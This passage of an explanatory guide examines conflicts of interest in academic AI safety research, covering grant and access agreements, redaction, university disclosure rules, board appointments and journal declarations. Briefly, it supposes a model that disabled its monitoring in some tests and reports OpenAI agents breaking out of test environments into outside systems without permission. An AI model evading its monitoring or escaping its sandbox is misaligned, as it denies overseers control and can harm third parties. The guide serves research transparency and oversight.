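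The appointment clause also affects which questions get studied, since a funder that picks the right person has little need to pick the topic. An academic at a company-funded institute told Clarke and colleagues that technology companies seemed to look for uncritical researchers who might already share their views. The universities that took Google's and DeepMind's money for chairs in Toronto, Cambridge and Oxford kept the strong version of the clause, under which the university makes the appointment.

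#### Suggestions about topics

Few funders dictate a topic, but many offer advice. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela said Facebook proposed to give "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which would make them "more actionable and impactful". The university told Williams that the researchers were free to ignore this advice. Researchers can ignore a funder's advice much more safely if the funder can't withdraw its money. Under the reported terms, a researcher who ignored Facebook's advice in the first year would have needed its money in the second.

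Google has a similar arrangement with economists who study digital markets. It agreed to fund a chair at UCLouvain in Belgium for four years, and the chair distributes the money to a network of researchers. According to Clarke and colleagues, the grants were worth €8,000 in 2019–20 and €16,000 the following year. Emilio Calvano, who helped set up the network, said Google had no influence over who received them. But his colleague Neil Gandal said that Google wanted work on "relevant" subjects and occasionally sent the network current policy debates. One was about the Digital Markets Act, a European law that threatened Google's business. Distributing the money through a university chair protects individual economists quite well, but Google can still suggest subjects.

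Some researchers prefer company grants because the company interferes less after the award. Sergio Splendore, a sociologist in Milan who won a Facebook grant in 2020, told the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that other funders had "absurd rules", whereas Facebook chose a project and then waited for the results. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, objects that Facebook alone chose the winners, so applicants had to guess what it would reject. Both could be right, since a funder can have a large say in the research question and then not interfere with the method.

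#### Reasons to stop paying

A funder needs to be able to stop paying, because a professor might commit fraud or leave, or the university might spend the money on something else. A strong payment clause lists these grounds for stopping, leaves out "at the company's discretion", and requires notice. Three months' notice is nearly useless to a student in the second year of a four-year doctorate, so the agreement should either cover students until they finish or commit the university to taking over their funding.

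Even a good clause wouldn't prevent informal pressure. In 2017 the New America Foundation, a Google-funded think tank in Washington, pushed out a team of researchers after one of them praised the European Union's decision to fine Google. Google denied any part in this, but Kayser-Bril says Google pressed the think tank's head to dismiss the team. The contract might not have resolved the dispute, because an employer can try to please a funder without being asked. A university can reduce this risk by barring funders from discussing individual staff with its managers, although the ban would be hard to enforce.

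#### Ownership and secrecy

Whoever owns the data or code that a paper depends on can block the paper by refusing to release them, even without a right to review it. Employment makes this more likely, because in Britain an employer normally owns what its employees create as part of their job. Facebook committed £1m over four years to a joint doctoral programme with UCL, or about £50,000 a year for each of the five students. The students were to be company employees, according to Williams (2021), in *How UCL's groundbreaking AI research became entangled in Facebook's net*. A student in this position needs a contract that changes the default on ownership.

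Williams asked whether the students would have to sign non-disclosure agreements, whether Facebook would check their research against its business interests, and what terms UCL had negotiated to protect them. Facebook replied that it would encourage students to publish and to share their code. UCL said its funding depended on being able to share the findings. Neither directly answered the questions about non-disclosure agreements or contract terms. The students may have had all the freedom they needed, but Facebook's encouragement alone would not have given them a right to publish.

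Confidentiality clauses are a particular problem in safety research because the finding is often a fact about the company's product. In the earlier hypothetical case, students found that a model would help with attacks on hospital networks. If the agreement covers "all non-public information about the model", the company can claim that the students' own discovery is confidential. A good clause would exclude the group's findings and let the group warn a named government body about a serious danger immediately, even if the public has to wait for technical details.

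Publishing the agreement would let outsiders check all of this. A university can black out a company's legitimate secrets, such as the price of computing or the details of an unreleased model, and still show who appoints the director and when the money can stop. *Universitäre Industriekooperation, Informationszugang und Freiheit der Wissenschaft* (Gärditz, 2019), a legal opinion for a German civil rights group, addresses the two rights at stake, academic freedom and public access to information. Academic freedom is a poor argument for hiding a clause that gives a company power over academics, though universities sometimes treat secrecy as part of that freedom.

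### Publication, redaction and delay

OpenAI has made a more specific promise about publication than Facebook did in its public assurances in 2019. On 12 November 2026 it committed $2m to a research network on AI and children, run under the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI. The research teams keep control of their conclusions, and findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Facebook had said only that the institute in Munich need not report to it about publication. OpenAI's terms also cover results that a funder, or a discouraged researcher, might prefer not to publish.

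The announcement gives much less detail about the other freedoms. OpenAI did not name the teams, explain how the network would divide the money or give a research timetable. The reported promises also do not cover who chooses the teams or whether OpenAI can stop paying. The charter OpenAI signed alongside the grant includes protections for the research programme's independence, and their exact wording matters more than a summary of them.

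The choice of method also needs attention, because the money is for tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children, and someone has to decide what counts as harm. A tool that records only exposure to violent or sexual material, for example, would miss a lonely child who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day. OpenAI wants the evidence to inform products and policy, and it plans to engage with European policymakers on a proposed law about children online. It therefore has an interest in which harms the tools detect, even if every team is free to publish its findings.

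AI companies also have agreements with embedded assessors, outside experts who examine models and safety practices from inside the company. These agreements have to deal with secrets more directly. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, the model-testing nonprofit, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

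Some redaction is reasonable, because an assessor might learn how a company protects its models from theft, and publishing that would help thieves. But a company could use a broad definition of "confidential" to remove the main result. Suppose assessors find that a model disabled its monitoring in 12 of 200 tests. The company could remove the name of the monitoring software without affecting the finding, but removing the number 12 would hide how often the model did this. The agreement should therefore list what the company can remove, and let the assessors mark each removal and say publicly if the redactions have made their conclusions misleading.

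Delaying a report can do as much damage as redacting it if the model is released in the meantime. If assessors finish in March, the company releases the model in April and the report comes out in June, customers and regulators go two months without it. OpenAI can only request a delay, so an assessor is formally free to refuse, but refusing may be difficult for one who hopes to return next year. Even METR, which takes no company money, depends on the companies for this kind of access.

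University research contracts commonly give a company 30 to 60 days to review a draft. That is long enough to spot a trade secret or file a patent, and usually long enough to start fixing a dangerous flaw. An academic group should be wary of a longer review period unless the extension is for one specific flaw and has an end date. The term "independent evaluator" covers groups with different terms, so the group should also ask whether it would get the terms Anthropic gave METR or the more limited ones it gives other evaluators.

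### Access to models, computing and data

An access agreement may give a company a lot of influence even if it involves no money. Most of its clauses have an equivalent in a funding contract, though they look different. Approving a research plan works like approving a topic, and closing an account works like stopping payment. Because access has no obvious cash value, people can easily leave these agreements out when they add up a group's support from companies.

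#### Approval of research designs

Companies often ask for a research plan before they grant special access. They have good reason to, since some experiments could expose private data or produce instructions for a weapon. But reviewing plans also lets a company reject studies likely to embarrass it before they start. A rejected plan usually produces no paper, so readers never find out about it. This is harder to detect than censorship of a finished result, which the researchers could still leak.

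In the strong version, an outside panel decides which plans to accept, and publishes its criteria and the number of plans it rejects. The company can still object on security or privacy grounds, but it has to explain why to people it doesn't employ.

Credits can give a company a less obvious form of design approval, because its ordinary terms of use generally forbid customers to seek dangerous output from its models, which a safety test may require. A group with $50,000 of free credits could lose its account for doing the research it wanted them for. It needs written permission that covers the planned tests and the accounts it will use. It should also ask how long the company will keep the tested version available, since other researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model that has been withdrawn.

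#### Duties to delete

Many data agreements require researchers to delete the data when the project ends, when a user removes a post or when the company asks. Deletion protects the people in the data, who may never have agreed to take part in a study. But it also means that if a critic later questions the analysis, the researchers can't rerun it and other outsiders can't check it. The company may still have the data, which gives it an advantage in any argument about the results.

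A company can also use a deletion clause as leverage. In May 2023 the i, a British newspaper, reported that Twitter, now X, had told academics to delete data obtained under older contracts unless they signed new ones costing $42,000 a month. Researchers who had relied on cheap access for years had to pay about half a million dollars a year or lose the data behind their work. A better clause lets the university keep a secure copy, with names removed, for checking published results, and allows immediate deletion only for privacy or legal reasons.

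#### Losing access

A company that controls access can punish a critic without affecting the critic's salary. Kayser-Bril reports that in 2021 Facebook shut down a monitoring project by New York University researchers and pressed AlgorithmWatch to destroy a tool that monitored Instagram's feed. AlgorithmWatch, a party to one of the disputes, published the report. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Both projects collected data from volunteers without a special access agreement, so a group that refuses such an agreement can still face pressure from the company.

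For a university group with an access agreement, losing access is most harmful halfway through a project. Doctoral students who have spent two years studying one company's unreleased models could be left without a thesis if the company closes their accounts after a critical paper, even though they would keep their stipends. A strong agreement would guarantee access until the approved project ends, allow suspension only for a stated breach, and let the group appeal to someone outside the company.

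#### Social Science One

Even an agreement with good terms on money and publication can fail if the company controls the data. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford launched Social Science One in April 2018 to let academics study Facebook's effects on elections and democracy. They tried to avoid the usual conflicts of interest. Charitable foundations, not Facebook, paid for the research, outside academics reviewed the proposals, and researchers could publish without Facebook's approval.

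Facebook then took almost two years to provide the main dataset. It had promised information on the web links that people shared, but its staff and lawyers struggled to release this without exposing individual users. They had some reason to be cautious, as the project began just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had passed Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. By August 2019 the foundations were threatening to withdraw. The full dataset arrived in February 2020, with random noise added to protect privacy. Researchers on short contracts could do little in the meantime, because the right to publish didn't help them without data to analyse.

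The data also contained a serious error. In September 2021 The New York Times reported that Facebook had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it had not been able to identify, although it had told researchers that the data covered everyone. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Facebook apologised and said it had made a mistake, and there is no good evidence that it misled anyone deliberately. But people without clear political views may well respond to misinformation differently from committed partisans, so the omission could have changed the answers to the questions the project was meant to study.

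A deadline would have helped with the delay, especially if Facebook had to pay the researchers for missing it. The data also needed an independent check against Facebook's own systems, because users were missing from it. Academics who later studied the 2020 American election with Meta also had to rely on data that the company controlled. The same problem could arise in AI safety research if a company promises a group its newest model but provides an older one, or removes the worst cases from the misuse records it supplies.

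### Questions to ask about any agreement

A reader who can't get the full text can send these questions to the university's research office. A refusal to answer is worth recording, although it could just reflect a general policy of secrecy.

1. How many documents make up the agreement, and can the public read them?
2. Who appoints the person in charge, and does the funder have to approve a replacement?
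3. Who chooses the topics, and does the funder see proposals before work begins?
4. How much money has already arrived, and for what reasons can the funder withhold the rest?
5. What happens to students and temporary staff if the money or access ends early?
6. Can the funder redact or delay a publication, on what grounds and for how many days?
7. Who owns the data, code and results?
8. Can researchers report a serious danger if the information is otherwise confidential?
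9. When must the company provide the promised model or data, and who can check that it is complete?
10. What must researchers delete, and can anyone check their results afterwards?

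## Checking the university's rules on gifts, outside jobs and shareholdings

A good contract limits what a funder can do with its grant, but it doesn't cover the consulting fee the funder also pays a professor, or the shares in a spouse's account. Universities have their own rules for those, which usually work in this order: officials review a gift before accepting it, researchers declare their personal interests each year, a committee decides how to handle any conflict, and managers approve outside jobs. Some universities also have rules for their own investments and leaders. The people deciding at each step usually work for an institution that gains money or talent if they say yes.

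### Reviewing a gift

Gift review often starts with fundraising staff, whose job is to bring money in. They check the donor's background and pass large or awkward offers to a committee or to the head of the university. At Cambridge, for example, a committee advises the vice-chancellor on large gifts. Under its guidelines on benefactions, the university considers whether a gift would create unacceptable conflicts of interest and whether the money comes from activity that limited freedom of inquiry or suppressed research. A gift from an AI company that had cut off researchers after a critical paper might fail the second test, but only if the committee knew what the company had done.

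In 2009 the London School of Economics accepted a pledge of £1.5m from a foundation headed by Saif al-Islam Gaddafi. He was a son of Libya's ruler and had recently received a doctorate from the school. The money was for a research centre, whose co-director then briefly joined the foundation's board. The school's director resigned over its Libyan links in 2011, and an inquiry by Lord Woolf, a former Lord Chief Justice, criticised the school's checks on the donor. The gift, the degree and the board seat probably looked less alarming separately than together.

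The academics who want the gift have their own reasons to support it. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (Kirkham, 2022) says that universities increasingly measure researchers' grant income and set targets for it. Company money then raises the targets for everyone, including colleagues who would rather not take it. Kirkham proposes that universities stop counting company grants as a sign of good performance, and charge a heavy overhead on them to pay for research that companies won't fund. But the overhead would also give the university another reason to accept company money.

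The number of offers a university refuses is a poor measure of how strict its review is. Oxford, for example, turned down none of the big technology firms' offers, which could mean that nobody examined them closely or that fundraisers dropped the doubtful ones early. A more useful measure is how many offers the committee changed, and what it changed.

### The researcher's declaration

In the United States, the federal rule that applies to a project depends on who funds it. The stricter of the two main rules covers research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. This rule, *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), requires researchers to tell their university about any "significant financial interest" that reasonably appears related to their university work. For a listed company, this means pay over the past twelve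 months and shares that together exceed $5,000. For an unlisted company, it means pay above $5,000 or any shares. Options count as shares, and the interests of a spouse or dependent child count as the researcher's own. Researchers must also report travel that a company pays for. A parallel rule for research contracts, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses the same definition and $5,000 threshold.

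A computer scientist is more likely to be funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). The rule in NSF's *Chapter IX* exempts shares worth up to $10,000 if they make up no more than 5% of the company, and separately exempts payments of up to $10,000 over twelve months. Researchers declare their interests when they apply for a grant, then update the declaration every year or whenever they acquire a new interest.

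The table assumes that each interest is related to the research and that the researcher has no others.

| Researcher's interest | Must declare under the health rule? | Must declare under the NSF rule? |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 of shares in a listed AI company | Yes | No |
| $3,000 in fees and $3,000 of shares from one listed company | Yes, because the sum is $6,000 | No |
| $2,000 stake in an unlisted start-up, 1% of the company | Yes | No |
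| $2,000 stake in an unlisted start-up, 10% of the company | Yes | Yes, because it exceeds 5% |
| $60,000 consulting fee | Yes | Yes |
| $250,000 university salary from a chair the company endowed | No | No |
| Seat on a company's governing body with no pay or shares | No | No |

Neither rule applies to projects funded solely by a company or foundation, which are common in AI safety. Universities can extend their own policies to these projects, and some do. The University of California, which includes Berkeley, has a policy specifically for NSF and NASA grants, and its *Disclosure of Financial Interests and Management of Conflicts of Interest* says that researchers may also have to count a registered domestic partner's interests. California law covers part of what the federal rules leave out by requiring lead researchers at the state's public universities to declare personal interests in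 most private sponsors.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which campaigns for academic freedom, has urged universities to regulate conflicts of interest in every relevant discipline, not only medicine, and to publish all declarations and industry research contracts. Its book-length *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships* (2014) covers intellectual property, freedom to publish, conflicts of interest among academics and administrators, and grievance procedures. The principles aren't binding on their own, so the book includes wording that staff can add to faculty handbooks and union agreements.

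Publishing every declaration in full would expose a lot of private financial information, including that of spouses who did not choose an academic career. Publishing only the company's name and a rough range for the amount would give readers most of what they need.

### A chair paid for through the university

The second-to-last row of the table describes a serious gap for anyone assessing an AI safety group. The health rule says that a significant financial interest does not include "salary, royalties, or other remuneration paid by the Institution" to someone it employs. The NSF rule has a similar exclusion for pay from the organisation applying for the grant. If an AI company funds a university chair and the university pays the professor, the professor has nothing to declare under either definition. The 1995 version of the health rule also had this exclusion (Federal Register, 2011).

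The health rule can give odd results. It treats the $5,001 a year a professor earns advising a listed AI company as a significant financial interest, but not a $250,000 salary funded entirely by the same company's gift.

For an endowed chair, the exclusion is reasonable, because the company can't cut the professor's pay and declarations would be useless if every professor had to list an ordinary salary. The exclusion makes much less sense for a post funded for a fixed term. An American researcher funded on terms like those reported for Facebook's grant in Munich would have a strong reason to keep the company happy, but the federal definition would still exclude the salary.

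Several other rules could reveal such a company-funded chair. Gift review is best placed to do so, because officials see the agreement before the university signs it. NSF's research security rules, which are separate from its conflict rules, also require lead researchers to list their current support and in-kind contributions and to correct omissions. This requirement covers a company's research grant or a large block of computing credits better than a chair, because true gifts generally fall outside it. A university's policy on institutional conflicts should cover the chair, and a journal may ask authors about it. But the people who hold this information have to share it. If the gift office knows who pays for the chair and the conflicts committee sees only personal declarations, neither may notice that the professor is testing the donor's model.

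### The committee's management plan

Once a researcher declares an interest, one or more reviewers chosen by the university decide whether it is a conflict. Under both federal rules, an interest is a conflict if it could "directly and significantly affect the design, conduct, or reporting" of the research. Even conscientious reviewers work for an employer that could lose a grant or a well-known professor if they are strict.

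NSF requires universities to manage, reduce or eliminate conflicts of interest before spending the grant. It says a university's reviewers can, for example, require public disclosure, monitoring by independent reviewers, or a change to the research plan. They can also remove the researcher from part of the project, or require the researcher to sell the shares or end the relationship that creates the conflict.

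Suppose a professor who earns $60,000 a year advising an AI company wants to test how often the company's model helps with cyberattacks. Publicly disclosing this income would warn readers, but the professor could still choose a forgiving threshold. It would be better for someone without ties to the company to set the threshold before the tests begin, and for an outside statistician to receive all the results. This would take some time and money, but the university would keep the professor's expertise.

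NSF also lets reviewers allow the research to go ahead without conditions if conditions would be ineffective or unfair and if scientific progress, technology transfer or public welfare outweighs the possible harm. A determined committee could use scientific progress to justify allowing many conflicts. The university must tell NSF's lawyers when it uses this exception or can't manage a conflict, but it can deal with other conflicts internally.

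The health rule gives outsiders access to more information. Universities must report conflicts to the funding agency, and must either post key details of senior researchers' conflicts online or answer a written request for them within five business days. An outsider who knows that a safety researcher has health funding should therefore send a request. Universities don't have to disclose interests they decided were not conflicts, so a reply that lists none doesn't show that the researcher has no company ties.

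### Seats on a company's governing body

Universities also have to consider conflicts of commitment, in which outside work takes time or attention that a professor owes the university. Many American universities allow about one day of outside work a week, often with approval from a department head or dean, who may want to keep a star professor happy or build a relationship with the company. The AAU, an association of leading research universities, says its members need policies to review outside work related to industry. It has also commented on a proposed NASA rule that would require grant recipients to disclose conflicts of commitment.

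#### Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and OpenAI

Zico Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and studies the safety and robustness of AI models. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, and OpenAI (2024) said the appointment would strengthen its governance with expertise in safety and alignment. He also joined the board's safety and security committee, which then included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The following month Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the change was apparently meant to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

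Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter's four-person committee could halt the release of a model it considered unsafe. By September 2026, the committee had the final say on new models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The best case for letting professors take such seats is that someone has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and a professor with tenure elsewhere can risk losing the position. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a related argument when he joined the committee that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry was not on track to reduce it enough. He thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it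 did the work well. He also said that joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge AI developers on behaviour and results they can verify.

The main drawback for the public is that a director may have to keep quiet. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and entered outside computer systems without permission. By the time of the Chinese report, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. He may have been pressing the company hard in private, but a professor of AI safety with no seat on the board could have told the public what he thought of the incidents.

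Kolter's position as a department head is another problem, because department heads usually influence hiring, teaching loads and pay. A junior colleague might hesitate before publishing an attack on OpenAI's newest model. A sensible management plan would have a dean make those decisions for anyone who studies OpenAI, and would keep Kolter out of any deal between the company and the university.

Carnegie Mellon University announced Kolter's appointment in *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. Neither the university nor OpenAI appears to have published a management plan, so it is unclear whether he has one. If he leads NSF-funded work that could affect OpenAI, he would normally have to declare his pay from the company if it exceeds $10,000 a year. NSF exempts income from advisory committees of nonprofits, and a university could try to use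 that exemption because Kolter's committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. However, the committee can block a product, which goes well beyond advising. The equivalent exemption in the health rule would be harder to use, since it covers only bodies such as governments, universities and teaching hospitals.

#### Christopher Stubbs at Harvard and Anthropic

On 21 October 2026 Anthropic named the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The conflict mostly concerns his work for Harvard on AI, since he isn't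 an AI safety researcher.

Until that month Stubbs advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI. He helped it get access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude, and helped write guidance on using them. The faculty's dean announced on 1 October that Stubbs was stepping down as adviser, less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his new role, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). There is no public evidence that Anthropic approached him while he was arranging access to Claude. But he was to stay on the faculty's generative AI committee, and he should leave the room whenever it discusses Anthropic or Anthropic's competitors.

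The federal rules might not require Stubbs to declare anything. Anthropic (2026) says that trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Unless he receives enough pay or some other benefit, he may have no significant financial interest, even though he helps choose the board of one of the world's most valuable companies. Davis and Stark's broader definition of a conflict, which includes loyalties, would cover the role, as would a university rule that requires approval for outside positions, whether paid or unpaid.

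Harvard does not appear to have said what it required of Stubbs. He referred The Harvard Crimson's questions to Anthropic, and the faculty did not immediately reply. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust is also hard to examine, because its governing agreement isn't public and it doesn't have to make public filings, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

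How much good a trustee can do depends on whether the trust could win a dispute with the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's control of the board also exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put Amodei on that committee. Stubbs may still prevent some bad decisions, but the public benefit is easier to see in Kolter's case because his committee can stop a release.

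### Dual appointments and leave

A professor with a company job has a more ordinary conflict than a trustee, because the company pays the professor a salary and can stop paying it. Henry Shevlin, associate director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, was due to start as a philosopher at Google DeepMind in May 2026 while teaching and researching part-time at the centre. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported that he would work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparation for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can).

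The centre's main grant came from a charity, so a reader who looked only at its funders would miss Shevlin's link to DeepMind. He works on overlapping subjects for Cambridge and DeepMind, which makes him useful to both but makes it harder to tell which one he is working for. Cambridge could reasonably let him keep teaching and writing about consciousness, but have someone else lead any project that compares DeepMind's models with a competitor's. The news report doesn't say what conditions the university set.

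Harvard encourages such arrangements. In 2024 it launched Catalyst Professorships to help current professors maintain ties with the private sector. Of the first three holders, Boaz Barak has a technical post at OpenAI and Michael Brenner does AI research for Google. When a dean has created a programme to promote outside jobs, the dean's office will find it harder to tell a professor that one of those jobs goes too far.

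The main argument for dual appointments is that a professor who also works inside a lab can see how it trains and tests unreleased models, then teach students what matters and steer them away from problems the company solved a year ago. The company also gets a colleague who is used to open publication. But much of what the professor learns will be confidential, and students may not know whether their supervisor is avoiding a topic because it is dull or because of a promise to the company. Universities could help by giving each of these students a second supervisor with no company ties.

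Leave separates the two jobs better, because the professor does them one after the other. The physicist Douglas Finkbeiner, who succeeded Stubbs as Harvard's AI adviser, spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Stubbs was himself about to join Anthropic's trust when the faculty replaced him. Finkbeiner probably knows a great deal about what these models can do, which is a good reason to ask for his advice but a weaker one for letting him choose between suppliers.

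Under both federal rules, a salary stops counting about twelve months after the last payment. A professor back from leave could soon have no pay to declare but still have friends at the company and hope to return. OpenAI's protocols for its outside assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, address this with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Universities could similarly have a professor returning from a lab wait, perhaps a year, before advising on buying its products or leading an evaluation of its models.

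### Shares and options

A professor can still hold shares after a job ends and the twelve-month limit on salaries has passed. Shares also give the professor a personal stake in news about the company. When Anthropic's share price fell from $95 to $87.64 within days of the listing, a professor with 10,000 shares would have lost $73,600. That professor could reasonably fear a similar fall if a colleague found a dangerous flaw in Claude.

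Anthropic's stock market listing also loosened the health rule for its shareholders. While the company was private, a researcher with related work had to declare even a single share. Now someone with no other income from Anthropic can hold 57 shares, worth just under $5,000 at $87.64 each, without declaring them. This exemption is sensible, because 57 shares are unlikely to influence many professors. The rule also exempts mutual funds and retirement accounts whose investments the researcher doesn't control, so an ordinary pension fund that owns Anthropic shares doesn't count.

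Selling the shares is the cleanest solution, but it isn't always possible. A professor who earned shares while working at Anthropic might have to wait until spring 2027 to sell most of them, as many of its employees must. Until then, the university would have to keep the professor out of the affected research.

Start-up shares are even harder to sell, and a small company's value may depend on a few customers. Datadog's *Zico Kolter* describes Kolter as a co-founder and the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. Bajwa reported that Kolter was also chief expert at the engineering firm Bosch. If Kolter has Gray Swan shares, as co-founders usually do, the health rule would require him to declare them, whatever their value, if they related to his university work. The NSF rule would require him to declare a stake above 5% or worth more than $10,000 if the research could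 affect the company.

Gray Swan sells AI security, so it gains when customers worry about unsafe models, and these shares could tempt a researcher to exaggerate a danger. Kolter's OpenAI role could tempt him to understate one. The two interests don't cancel out, because a study might affect only one of the companies. A reviewer would therefore need to know about both.

There is a good argument for allowing such companies, because a safety technique protects people only if it is used, and a start-up can turn a published technique into something people use. But outsiders usually can't see how many shares a professor owns. Stock market filings cover directors, senior executives and very large shareholders, which leaves out nearly all academics, and private companies disclose even less.

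### The university's own interests

The federal rules on personal interests don't cover the university itself, so they don't apply when it owns shares in an AI company, asks that company for a donation and buys its software. The AAU has published a report on both individual and institutional conflicts, but each university decides how far to follow such advice. The usual safeguards are to separate the people who invest the endowment from those who oversee research, and to send conflicts involving senior leaders to a committee with outside members. Those leaders often help choose the committee, so it matters who can remove its members.

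Separating investment from research doesn't help much when the conflict involves a member of the university's governing body. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has sat on the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, since 2019. He joined Anthropic's trust in January 2026. As a trustee he was supposed to be independent of the company's management, but he left in August to join management as Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. According to Anthropic, he was also a professor at Stanford Law School and a senior fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

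In September 2026 Harvard announced that it would invest $150m in research and infrastructure. Its schools will get $100m directly, and the other $50m will support university-wide research priorities and computing, including wider access to commercial AI models. There is no sign that Cuéllar influenced the plan, and the Corporation may never discuss which models to buy. But a Harvard researcher who wants to publish something that harms Anthropic works for a university that Cuéllar, an Anthropic executive, helps govern. Harvard could remove much of the doubt by saying publicly which decisions he stays out of and who checks that he does.

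## Checking what researchers disclose

Universities usually don't publish what professors disclose to them, so everyone else has to rely on what professors disclose in their papers, normally in a sentence or two at the end. What a paper discloses depends on the publisher's rules and the author's willingness to follow them. Among papers on social media in leading journals, most of those with company ties did not disclose them.

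### What journals and conferences ask for

Journals ask about an author's recent past as well as the project itself, but they define "recent" differently. *Science* goes back five years, *PNAS* (the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences) four and *Nature* three, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). If an AI company's grant to a professor ended in June 2022 and the professor submitted a paper about that company's models in May 2026, the grant would be recent enough to disclose at *Science* and *PNAS* but not at *Nature*.

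| Where the paper appears | How far back the author must look | Must the author declare the 2022 grant? |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* | Five years | Yes |
| *PNAS* | Four years | Yes, by a month |
| *Nature* | Three years | No |
| NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | Three years, in accepted papers only | No |
| Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) | No mandatory statement as of February 2025 | No |

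The last two rows matter most for AI safety research, because much of it is never published in a journal. It appears at conferences or as preprints, which are papers that authors post online before or without peer review.

NeurIPS has fairly demanding written disclosure rules. In its *Funding Transparency Statement*, authors answer two questions about the 36 months before submission. The first is about support for the paper itself, including staff, data work, chips and cloud computing. The second is about support received outside the project, such as lecture fees, part-time jobs, advisory board fees and donated hardware, from any organisation broadly relevant to the work. There is no minimum amount, so a $500 lecture fee counts, although it is far below the thresholds in the American rules for universities. A salary that a company pays through the university should count too, since the first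 question covers staff.

The questions are vaguer about other benefits. None of the conference's examples involves shares, early access to an unreleased model, or a chair that a company endowed ten years ago. The second question ends with a request for sources of revenue, so a professor with many shares that pay no dividend might decide the question doesn't apply.

Authors add their disclosures only after NeurIPS has accepted the paper. Submissions are anonymous, and NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to leave out acknowledgements at that stage, so reviewers judge a safety test without knowing who paid for it. Anonymity is meant to stop reviewers from favouring famous names. But NeurIPS never requires a declaration for a paper it rejects, and authors can post a preprint under their names before the decision. For a striking safety result, the preprint is often the version that journalists and officials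 read.

The conference also tries to prevent conflicts of interest among reviewers by hiding each submission from anyone who has shared an employer with an author in the past three years, and from the authors' relatives, doctoral supervisors and recent co-authors. This stops people from reviewing their friends, but it does much less to prevent a Google reviewer from being assigned a university paper on a flaw in Google's model, because the reviewer and the authors have not shared an employer.

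Bosten and Kleinberg found in February 2025 that the code of ethics for ACL's conferences, which publish much of the research on language models, did not require authors to include a conflict-of-interest statement. Those authors had to include one whenever they published in an academic journal. Bosten and Kleinberg suggested adding a simple statement or checkbox at submission, which would take almost no effort. Conferences revise their instructions every year, so a reader checking a paper from ACL, ICML (a large machine-learning conference) or FAccT (a conference on fairness and accountability) needs the instructions for the year it appeared.

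### The ties behind 295 social media papers

Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested how well declarations work by searching for the ties independently. They examined 295 papers about social media, with 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four sister journals. For each author, they looked for years in which that person had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or published with their employees. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source. They counted a paper as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had such a link within the journal's time limit.

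| What the team looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| An explicit declaration of a competing interest | 13% |
| A company tie identifiable anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| A disclosable tie, found by any method | 49% |
| A disclosable tie, among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests | 42% |

The Berkman Klein Center's headline, *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry*, comes from the gap between 20% and 49%. The last row is more worrying for anyone who relies on declarations. The team found no tie in 51% of all the papers, and in 58% of those that declared no competing interests. The usual sentence, "the authors declare no competing interests", could therefore make a reader only slightly more confident that a paper had no ties.

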